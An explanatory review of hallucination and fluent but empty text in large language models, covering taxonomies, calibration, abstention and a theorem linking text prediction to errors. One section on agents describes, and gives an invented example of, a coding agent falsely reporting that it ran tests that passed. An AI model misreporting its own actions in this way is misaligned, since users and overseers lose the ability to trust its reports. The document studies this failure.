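# Hallucination and Confident, Wordy but Empty Text in Large Language Models: Kinds, Causes, User Trust and Teaching

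## Two failures of fluent text, and what is needed to understand them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their output is nearly always grammatical and well organised, but it can still fail the reader. Sometimes the model states something false or unsupported, fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers call this hallucination, though their exact definitions differ. The model can also produce empty text, which is fluent and well formed but gives the reader little or no usable information, whether or not any sentence in it is false.

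Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a short example of hallucination. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it was a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are invented, and Claude's does not even fit the letters. PGGB actually stands for both the PanGenome Graph Builder, genomics software described in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024), and the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for people who work in film and television. ChatGPT did say that the letters can mean different things in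 different contexts, but that is true of abbreviations in general and casts no doubt on the expansion it gave.

For empty text, take the question "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" and the following answer, an invented specimen that no model produced:

> Cooking pasta at altitude is a subject that many home cooks find both interesting and rewarding. A number of factors come into play, and understanding them can make a real difference to the result. Altitude affects the cooking process in several important ways, and the extent of these effects will depend on the circumstances. The type of pasta, the equipment and personal preference all have a part in the outcome. By keeping these considerations in mind and making adjustments where necessary, cooks at any elevation can enjoy a satisfying meal.

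That passage is ninety words long, and it would be hard to find a false sentence in it. Fourteen words are enough to answer the question: water boils at a lower temperature there, so the pasta cooks in cooler water.

### False, sure and empty

People who complain about chatbots often confuse three properties: being false, sounding sure and saying little. Each can occur without the other two, as in some possible answers to a simpler question.

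| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | False | Sounds sure | Says little |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not certain, but I think it's Sydney." | yes | no | no |
| "It is Canberra." | no | yes | no |
| "It may be one of the bigger cities, though perhaps not." | no | no | yes |
| "It is Sydney." | yes | yes | no |
| "The capital undoubtedly plays a vital part in the life of the nation." | no | yes | yes |

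"It is Sydney" is a hallucination. The hedged version of the same mistake is an ordinary error, because readers can see from the hedge that it may be wrong. The sentence about the life of the nation is a short example of empty text.

The last column tests whether an answer makes any claim that would settle the question if it were true. A broader test, such as whether the answer gives the reader usable information, would count every false answer as empty. "Sydney" would settle the question if it were true, and anyone with an atlas can see that it is false. The pasta answer makes almost no claims, so there is nothing in it to look up. A cure for one failure can therefore leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Access to an atlas will stop a system from naming Sydney as the capital but won't reduce padding, and a system can easily avoid false statements by making hardly any statements at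 all.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of others. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this until it picks a special stop token. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

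Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. If one token has a probability of 0.08 and the next, given the first, has a probability of 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.04. This is the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that it is true, since one fact can be worded in many ways and each wording gets only a share of the probability.

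The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web. At every position, the training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 2.5 for a token given 8%, about 0.7 for one given 50%, and zero for one given 100%. The program then changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. The text itself supplies the right continuation, so nobody has to label anything by hand. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this also means no statement in the training text is labeled true or false. The training text also ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff. GPT-5, released in August 2025,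 has a cutoff at the end of September 2024.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then kept going, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant breeders' rights and, finally, that 2009 was a common year starting on Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and then stopped.

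That further training, called post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example instructions paired with good responses. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Developers then use people's preferences to teach it which of two well-formed answers is better.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the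 chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The language model then generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

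Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". It is a proxy because it estimates what people would prefer when they read the answer. If people liked a wrong answer because it read well, similar answers get higher scores.

More recent post-training also uses tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, stresses that the check involves neither a person nor a learned judge. Developers rely heavily on this training for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked how many balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two more, such a model writes that 5 + 2 = 7 before giving 7 as the answer. The intermediate steps matter because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. A model that has to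 answer a hard problem in one or two tokens can do very little computation on it, and each written step adds some. Many chatbots show the reasoning separately from the answer or hide it.

A model generates text using only its parameters and its input. Retrieval adds to that input. Software searches the web or a collection of documents and inserts what it finds, and the model generates its answer from the question and the documents together. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna, whose answer no training text can contain. A model on its own can only make up a forecast or reply that it has none. If the model has tools, it can write a structured request, which the surrounding application sends to a weather service, and the reply is added to the input. Web search in chatbots works the same way. The fetched text makes some continuations much more probable, but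 the model is still predicting tokens, and nothing guarantees that it will repeat the documents correctly.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence can appear in an answer's wording ("it is certainly") or as a stated figure ("I am 80% sure"). It can also exist only as probabilities inside the model, which readers normally don't see. These three may disagree, so it helps to ask which one people mean when they call a model overconfident.

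Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, in whichever form, matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence will be right. A model that gets only 60 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a reader who trusts the 80% figure will expect 20 errors but find 40.

Averages over all answers can hide such errors. If the model gives another 100 answers at 40% confidence and 60 of them are also right, average confidence over all 200 answers is 60%, and so is accuracy, although every confidence figure was off by 20 points. Kalai and colleagues distinguish a weak test from a strict one using a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecaster passes the weak test if the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rained. Passing the strict test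 requires that it rained on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and so on. A common way to turn the strict test into one number is to sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. For the 200 answers above, this gives (100 × 20 + 100 × 20) / 200, or 20 points.

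A well-calibrated model can also make many mistakes. A model that is right 60 times out of 100 and states 60% confidence every time passes even the strict test, but its confidence figures don't help anyone find the 40 wrong answers.

To abstain is to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. Any of the three chatbots could have done so when asked about PGGB. OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Counting abstentions separately reveals differences between models with the same accuracy. If two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right, but one gets the other 40 wrong while the second abstains on 30 and gets 10 wrong, the first makes four times as many false statements. Calibration makes sensible abstention possible, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy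 can abstain when its confidence is too low for the stakes. An abstention contains few facts, but it isn't empty text, because a reader who sees "I don't know what PGGB stands for" knows to look elsewhere.

### Fluency as a sign of knowledge

Readers have long judged whether an author knows a subject by how the text is written, and for human authors this works tolerably well. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent years among physicists and learned some physics. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher Magnus borrows the term "interactional expertise" for this command of a field's language, and argues that in people it tends to accompany real knowledge, though some have always managed to be glib without it. Polish was also a sign of effort, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes how that sign disappears from research papers once every manuscript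 looks equally professional. A language model learns the style of every field in the same training and can write in it whether or not the claim at hand is right. This is one reason some philosophers call its output bullshit, in the technical sense of speech produced without concern for truth. Suppose that 90% of the people who know a subject write fluently about it, and 30% of those who don't. A reader who starts at even odds should then think it 75% likely that the author of a fluent text knows the subject. But if a model's right and wrong answers are both fluent 99% of the time, a reader who starts at even odds should still think a fluent answer only 50% likely to be right. Magnus concludes that a plausible style is no indication that one can trust a chatbot. On these figures that is correct, though a real model's right and wrong answers may differ a little in style, and a garbled answer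 would still be a warning.

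## How hallucinations are defined and classified

Researchers broadly agree that a hallucination is fluent text with something wrong in it. They disagree about what to check the text against, whether a claim that nobody can check counts, and whether an answer that admits doubt counts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first disagreement with an example. A user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

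### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The oldest classification still in wide use comes from work on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any stretch of words that the input document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document were allowed. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document doesn't contain.

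One of the documents Maynez and colleagues used was a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One summarisation system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because Khan and the office are both in the article, but there is no mention in it of Khan having held the office. Another system called the Conservative candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel isn't in the article, so that error is extrinsic. A third system added that the election was in 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article gives no year, but is correct. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions "factual hallucinations" and argued that they are acceptable when they improve the summary.

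Three annotators judged each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries written by four systems and by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that they added information not found in the source, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. These rates are for systems that predate chatbots. Pretrained systems made the largest share of true additions, so such additions have probably become more common since.

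Researchers now also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for questions asked without a source document, and the meaning of the terms has shifted. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define intrinsic hallucination as contradicting the source document, but their example is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, which contradicts the known answer rather than a document. Other researchers check extrinsic claims against outside knowledge or the model's training data, so two papers that report rates of extrinsic hallucination may have measured different things.

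### Factuality, faithfulness and kinds of conflict

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts hallucinations in general-purpose chatbots into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or supplied text, or contradict themselves.

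| Kind | Subtype | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | Known facts contradict the claim | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | No evidence can verify the claim | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The model does something other than what the user asked | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers that it is Paris |
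| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The response conflicts with the supplied text | The text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountain ranges |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The steps conflict with each other or with the result | From 2x = 8, the model concludes that x = 3 |

Factual contradictions divide into wrong entities, such as naming Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell, and wrong relations, such as saying that Edison invented the light bulb when he improved existing designs. Fabrications include overclaims, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is widely recognised as the start of green architecture.

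This scheme may be too broad. The answer "Paris" is true, and many people would call it a failure to follow an instruction rather than a hallucination. A single error rate over all five subtypes would combine failures to follow instructions, bad arithmetic and false history, which need different fixes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) extends the term further, to ethical violations and confusion about time.

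Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by what the text conflicts with:

- **Input-conflicting.** The response deviates from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the summary calls the friend Lucas.
- **Context-conflicting.** The response conflicts with the model's own earlier text. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and later calls the same person Stern, the name of Silver's predecessor.
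- **Fact-conflicting.** The response conflicts with established knowledge or cannot be verified by it. The model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

The two surveys use "context" differently. Huang and colleagues use it for text that the user provided, which Zhang and colleagues call "input". To keep their rule clear, Zhang and colleagues also count every unverifiable claim as a hallucination, though they admit that this includes harmless ones, such as an idea for a research paper. They exclude answers that are merely incomplete, biased or ambiguous. In their example of ambiguity, a model is asked for the capital of France and replies, "The capital of a European country." That answer is true but useless, so it belongs with empty text.

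### Choosing what to check against

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that both surveys confuse hallucination with factual error. In their view, a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data (extrinsic hallucination) or its input (intrinsic hallucination). In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it was not a hallucination because it agreed with the training data. Answering "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, would have been an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually true but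 an intrinsic hallucination by their definition, because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues draw this distinction for a practical reason. Newer information can fix an outdated answer, whereas a model with no information should abstain. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues ask models about Wikipedia articles, which most developers presumably train on, and about things that don't exist. Under their definition, a falsehood that some part of the training data supports, such as a popular myth from the web, is not a hallucination. The distinction helps developers decide what to fix, but a user who asks where the last Olympics were gets a wrong answer without warning whether the model says Tokyo, which is outdated, or Cape Town, which has never hosted them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that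 the definition also directly shapes what a benchmark measures, and so it affects published scores.

Liu and colleagues try to combine these definitions into one. The tester first chooses a reference world W, which might be a document, a database, a record of actions or the facts of the real world. A view function selects the part of W that is relevant to the input x, and a conflict policy P determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. The tester then breaks the output into separate claims and assigns each claim c a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown given W and P. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, a model might say that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and that he writes about alienation. This output is a hallucination because the first claim is false, even though the second is true.

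In the Sherlock Holmes case, the two researchers differ only over P. The reply is false if the passage overrides outside knowledge and true if outside knowledge overrides the passage. The scheme gives unverifiable claims the value unknown, such as a claim that Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. That value does not make the output a hallucination, but under Zhang and colleagues' rule it would be one. Liu and colleagues also distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and leave the second outside their definition unless it includes something testable, such as a figure of 70%. The scheme doesn't determine which world or policy a tester should choose, but it requires the tester to make that choice explicit. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluWorld, from artificial environments in which the reference world is complete.

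### A geometric taxonomy

Marín (2026) bases *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* on what software can detect from only a question, a response and perhaps a document. A sentence encoder converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that Marín treats as a point on a sphere. Training places related texts close together, so a small angle between two points means the texts are similar. Marín defines three types of hallucination by the position of the response's point on the sphere.

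When the user has supplied a document, a response is Type I if it is closer to the question than to the document. The test is the angle between the response and the question divided by the angle between the response and the document. A ratio below 1, such as 0.8 for angles of 40° and 50°, suggests that the model ignored the document.

A Type II response lies outside the question's "plausibility region", the area occupied by responses that share the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of correct ones. A response to a question about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, using the vocabulary of a neighbouring subject. A Type III response lies inside the region but is false. Marín's example is naming "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, which has almost the same position in the region as the correct answer, "Canberra".

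Marín predicts that angles cannot expose Type III errors, because encoders learn which texts are similar, not which are true. On 817 pairs of true and false answers about common misconceptions, Marín's main measure scored 0.535, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A trained classifier reached 0.731. Marín attributes this score to style, because the true answers were longer and more hedged. In another experiment, a non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, and a simple similarity test picked out the false answer in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the encoder. The range was 88% to 97% on a standard benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT had written on request. Marín concludes that such benchmarks partly measure traces left by the instruction to write false answers.

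All 212 false answers came from one person, and nobody has proved that Type III errors are inseparable for every encoder. The definitions of Types I and II also don't depend on whether an answer is true, so an accurate answer in unusual vocabulary could fall under Type II. The taxonomy describes what one family of detectors can catch better than it defines hallucination.

This taxonomy is easy to confuse with the one in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which also numbers its types from 1 to 3 but is based on clusters of token embeddings inside a model. Its types are drift towards the centre when the context is weak, convergence on the wrong cluster, and gaps where no cluster exists. A follow-up, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), tried to provoke each type in GPT-2, a small, old model, with mixed results.

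### Confident errors and the rewording test

The classifications so far mostly don't separate errors by whether the model had the right information stored or by how certain it was. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses both criteria. A high-certainty error is "certainty misalignment" if the model has the right information stored and an "uninformed guess" if it doesn't. The low-certainty counterparts are "hesitation" and "informed hedging". All four kinds count as hallucinations. Certainty here is a score computed from the model, which a reader would not see. To check their judgments about stored knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations in a way that can only bring out knowledge already present. This reduced errors by up to 22% where they had judged the knowledge present and by less than 8% where they had judged it absent.

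The definition of hallucination in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. It restricts hallucination to confident errors, where a response is confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Such errors give the reader no cue to check them. Many earlier definitions require a hallucination to be plausible, but Kim and colleagues point out that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so this requirement excludes almost nothing.

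They then reword the question and ask it again. If some rewording produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychological experiment in which researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many said two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. If no rewording produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

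Formally, c₀ is the original prompt for a question Q, and V(Q) is a set of other test conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase that adds no hints, an instruction such as "Return a concise answer only", and a setting for how much chance enters the choice of tokens. The response under condition c is r(c). If r(c₀) is correct, the label is NH, for no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, where c ranges over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

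- **Semantic illusion (SI):** r(c) is correct for some c.
- **Expressed uncertainty (UNK):** r(c) is correct for no c, and expresses uncertainty for some c.
- **Confabulation (CF):** r(c) is correct for no c, and expresses uncertainty for no c.

Suppose a model gives Sydney as Australia's capital, and a tester then tries ten paraphrases of the question. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the error is a confabulation. If one is "I don't know", the label is UNK, and if one is "Canberra", the label is SI regardless of the other nine.

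Adding paraphrases can move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back, because a correct answer still counts once it has been observed. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers the model cannot reach. To find out how many paraphrases are enough, Kim and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a pool of 30. With about ten paraphrases, agreement with the labels from the full pool reached a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across repeated conditions, the Llama model gave identical text only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. The recommended protocol is to use about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness and to publish a curve showing that the labels have settled.

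The instructions matter more than the number of paraphrases. The main tests used trivia and other short factual questions on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With no instruction to express doubt, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were UNK. When the same models were given a single added instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and UNK rose to 32%, while semantic illusions made up 64%.

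A lucky guess can also be mistaken for knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the variants correctly and Llama 13%. A model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday and picks a month at random ten times has a 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or 58%, chance of naming the right month at least once. If it did, the label would wrongly suggest that it has the knowledge. Real models repeat their guesses, so the effect should be smaller. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

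The labels also describe a question, not the answer a user saw. A model can confidently tell a user something false and still get the label UNK because it admitted doubt under another wording. Under the formal rule, a model that first says "I don't know" and then answers correctly after a rewording gets the label SI, which counts as a hallucination even though the model never said anything false. The scheme is therefore better for diagnosing a model than for counting the confident falsehoods its users receive. Kim and colleagues use it for diagnosis when they re-test 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

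They also reviewed all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Fewer than 35% require confidence, since some definitions in that group require only plausibility. In a survey of 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. Twenty-four volunteers may not represent the field, but the gap between what they recommend and what they do is hard to dismiss. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also criticises standard evaluations for not separating a confident mistake from one stated with suitable doubt.

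The audit also found that about 15% of the papers concluded a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those did not check whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would remove the error.

### False reports by agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, running commands or calling other software. It can hallucinate in its actions as well as its text. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines an agent's hallucination as an action unfaithful to its instructions, the history of the task or what it has observed. Clicking a button that isn't on the page would be a hallucination. A poor choice based on accurate information is an ordinary mistake.

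Agents' false reports about their own actions are particularly troublesome. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucinations" for claims to have completed steps that never took place. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has finer labels, including ones for actions missing from the record of the run, success claimed despite evidence of failure, and invented values such as file names or ID numbers. Anyone with the record can check these claims, but a user who reads only the final message cannot.

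### Six answers under six schemes

The following invented cases show how much depends on the scheme.

- **Wrong capital.** The model says "It is Sydney", but answers "Canberra" when the user rewords the question.
- **Hedged capital.** The model says "I'm not certain, but I think it's Sydney", and no rewording produces "Canberra".
- **Old Olympics.** A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says in 2026 that the last Summer Games were in Tokyo, however the user asks.
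- **Invented reference.** Asked to summarise a report and list its references, the model adds an article that does not exist, and does so under every rewording.
- **Lucky algebra.** Asked to solve 2x + 3 = 11, the model writes "2x = 9, so x = 4". The result is right and the working is wrong.
- **False report.** A coding agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed". The log shows that it never ran them.

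Marín's types depend on measured angles, so that column gives the likely result.

| Case | Maynez and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Marín | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong capital | Outside the scheme | Factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting | Extrinsic | Type III | Semantic illusion |
| Hedged capital | Outside the scheme | Factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting | Extrinsic | Type III | Not a hallucination (UNK) |
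| Old Olympics | Outside the scheme | Factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting | Not a hallucination | Type III | Confabulation |
| Invented reference | Extrinsic | Fabrication and context inconsistency | Input- and fact-conflicting | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Type II or III | Confabulation |
| Lucky algebra | Outside the scheme | Logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting | Intrinsic | Type III | Not a hallucination (NH) |
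| False report | Extrinsic, if the log is the source | Context inconsistency | Context-conflicting | Intrinsic | Type III | Outside the scheme |
| **Helps decide** | Whether the document alone can settle a claim | Whether to improve knowledge or obedience to the input | What to check the answer against | Whether to update the model or teach it to abstain | Whether an embedding-based detector could work | Whether to try rewording before adding documents |

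Only the invented reference is a hallucination under all six. The lucky algebra passes any test that grades final answers, including Kim and colleagues', but someone who copied the method would get the next equation wrong. The entries in Marín's column are nearly all the same because all but one of these cases clearly resemble correct answers in wording, and under that taxonomy angles should fail in such cases. Zhang and colleagues' question is the most practical for a reader with one answer on the screen, who can check it against the supplied text, the rest of the answer or an outside source. An engineer choosing a repair learns more from Kim and colleagues' test, if the question has a known answer.

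### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" comes from the Latin *hallucinari*, which *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) translates as "to wander in the mind". In psychology it means perceiving something that isn't there. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a language model's errors do not, so far, correspond to any mental state or subjective experience, and that some researchers therefore consider the word a misnomer. Some medical writers also say the word is stigmatizing.

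*Confabulation* (2024) points out that "confabulation" avoids the suggestion of sense experience, but it is still a psychiatric term for something that happens to people. Its clinical meaning is also narrow. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors in which knowledge seems to be missing, and keep "hallucination" as the general term. They cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That word implies nothing about perception or memory, but in everyday English it suggests an intention to deceive, and it fits an invented detail such as the Parisian tiger better than a miscopied name. "Bullshit", the term philosophers have proposed, covers true statements as well as false ones. "Hallucination" has survived mainly because it is already in common use.

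## How learning to predict text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues avoid disputes over how to define hallucination by proving a theorem about errors in general. They assume only that every plausible text is either valid or erroneous, and they treat hallucinations as errors that contain plausible falsehoods. According to the theorem, a model pretrained on text with no errors would still make things up. Real training text contains many errors, and models also repeat some of those.

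Some language models never make errors. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the theory mentions one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that copies passages from its error-free training text. Neither predicts new text well, so a proof that learning to predict text produces errors has to connect errors with good prediction.

### Generating text and judging it

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of erroneous ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The answer "I don't know" belongs to V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

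Kalai and colleagues then set up a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training text, so all of them are valid. The other half are errors, drawn at random from E with equal chances. A classifier has to label each text as valid or erroneous. Any language model can do this job, because it gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, the label is "valid"; otherwise it is "erroneous". The threshold is the probability that each error would get if a model spread everything evenly over the errors. With mis for the share of wrong labels, Theorem 1 sets a minimum error rate:

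> err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training source.

Suppose the only plausible texts about the birthday of an invented person, Mia Holdner, are "I don't know Mia Holdner's birthday" and 365 statements that each give a different date. Two texts are valid and 364 are erroneous, so the threshold is 1/364, or 0.27%. In the source, 80% of the texts about her birthday give the right date and 20% are "I don't know", but such texts are so rare that a training sample may contain none.

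| | Model that recalls the date | Model that guesses | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right date | 80% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Probability of each wrong date | 0% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Probability of "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of wrong labels (mis) | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Calibration gap (δ) | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Minimum error rate from Theorem 1 | 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
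| Actual error rate | 0% | 79.8% | 0% |

The guessing model gives the right date a probability below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly labels it an error. That date makes up 40% of the test, so the misclassification rate, mis, is 40%. The abstaining model has the same mis but makes no errors. Theorem 1 allows this because the abstaining model's δ is so large.

Pretraining discourages abstaining, so guessing is the best strategy for a model that doesn't know the date. A model that always abstains gives the right date a probability of zero, so its logarithmic penalty is infinite whenever the source gives the date. A model that abstains 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the dates has an average penalty of 8.4, compared with 5.2 for the guessing model and 0.5 for the model that recalls the date.

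Kalai and colleagues make this argument more generally. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a number close to 1, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 100%. The average penalty changes at a rate whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the penalty, so δ should be zero once training has settled at a minimum.

The proof of Theorem 1 treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold gets the label "valid". Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. A valid text below the threshold gets the label "erroneous". If such texts have total probability b in the source, they make up b/2 of the test, and doubling this gives b. A calibrated model must also give the texts below the threshold a total probability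 of about b. It can't give much of that to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

A more general theorem covers answers to questions. It replaces |V| with the largest number of valid answers for any question, and |E| with the smallest number of erroneous answers for any question.

### Birthdays and the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues work out how often a model is in the guessing model's position for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's.

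Their bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. If the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%.

The errors come from facts missing from the training text, but an estimator due to Alan Turing uses counts of the facts in the text to estimate how often missing ones will come up. If we hide one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others gives that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the hidden one, so it also has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday that the training text lacks.

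For a birthday missing from the training text, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues prove this in a supplement. Training can't depend on a date that isn't in the training text, so the date can be treated as if it were picked after training ended. However the classifier labels the possible dates, it will be wrong half the time on average. Missing birthdays account for about 20% of the source, so mis is at least about 10%, and Theorem 1 doubles that lower bound to about 20%.

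The full statement, Theorem 3, includes some corrections. With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, there is at least a 99% chance that

> err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

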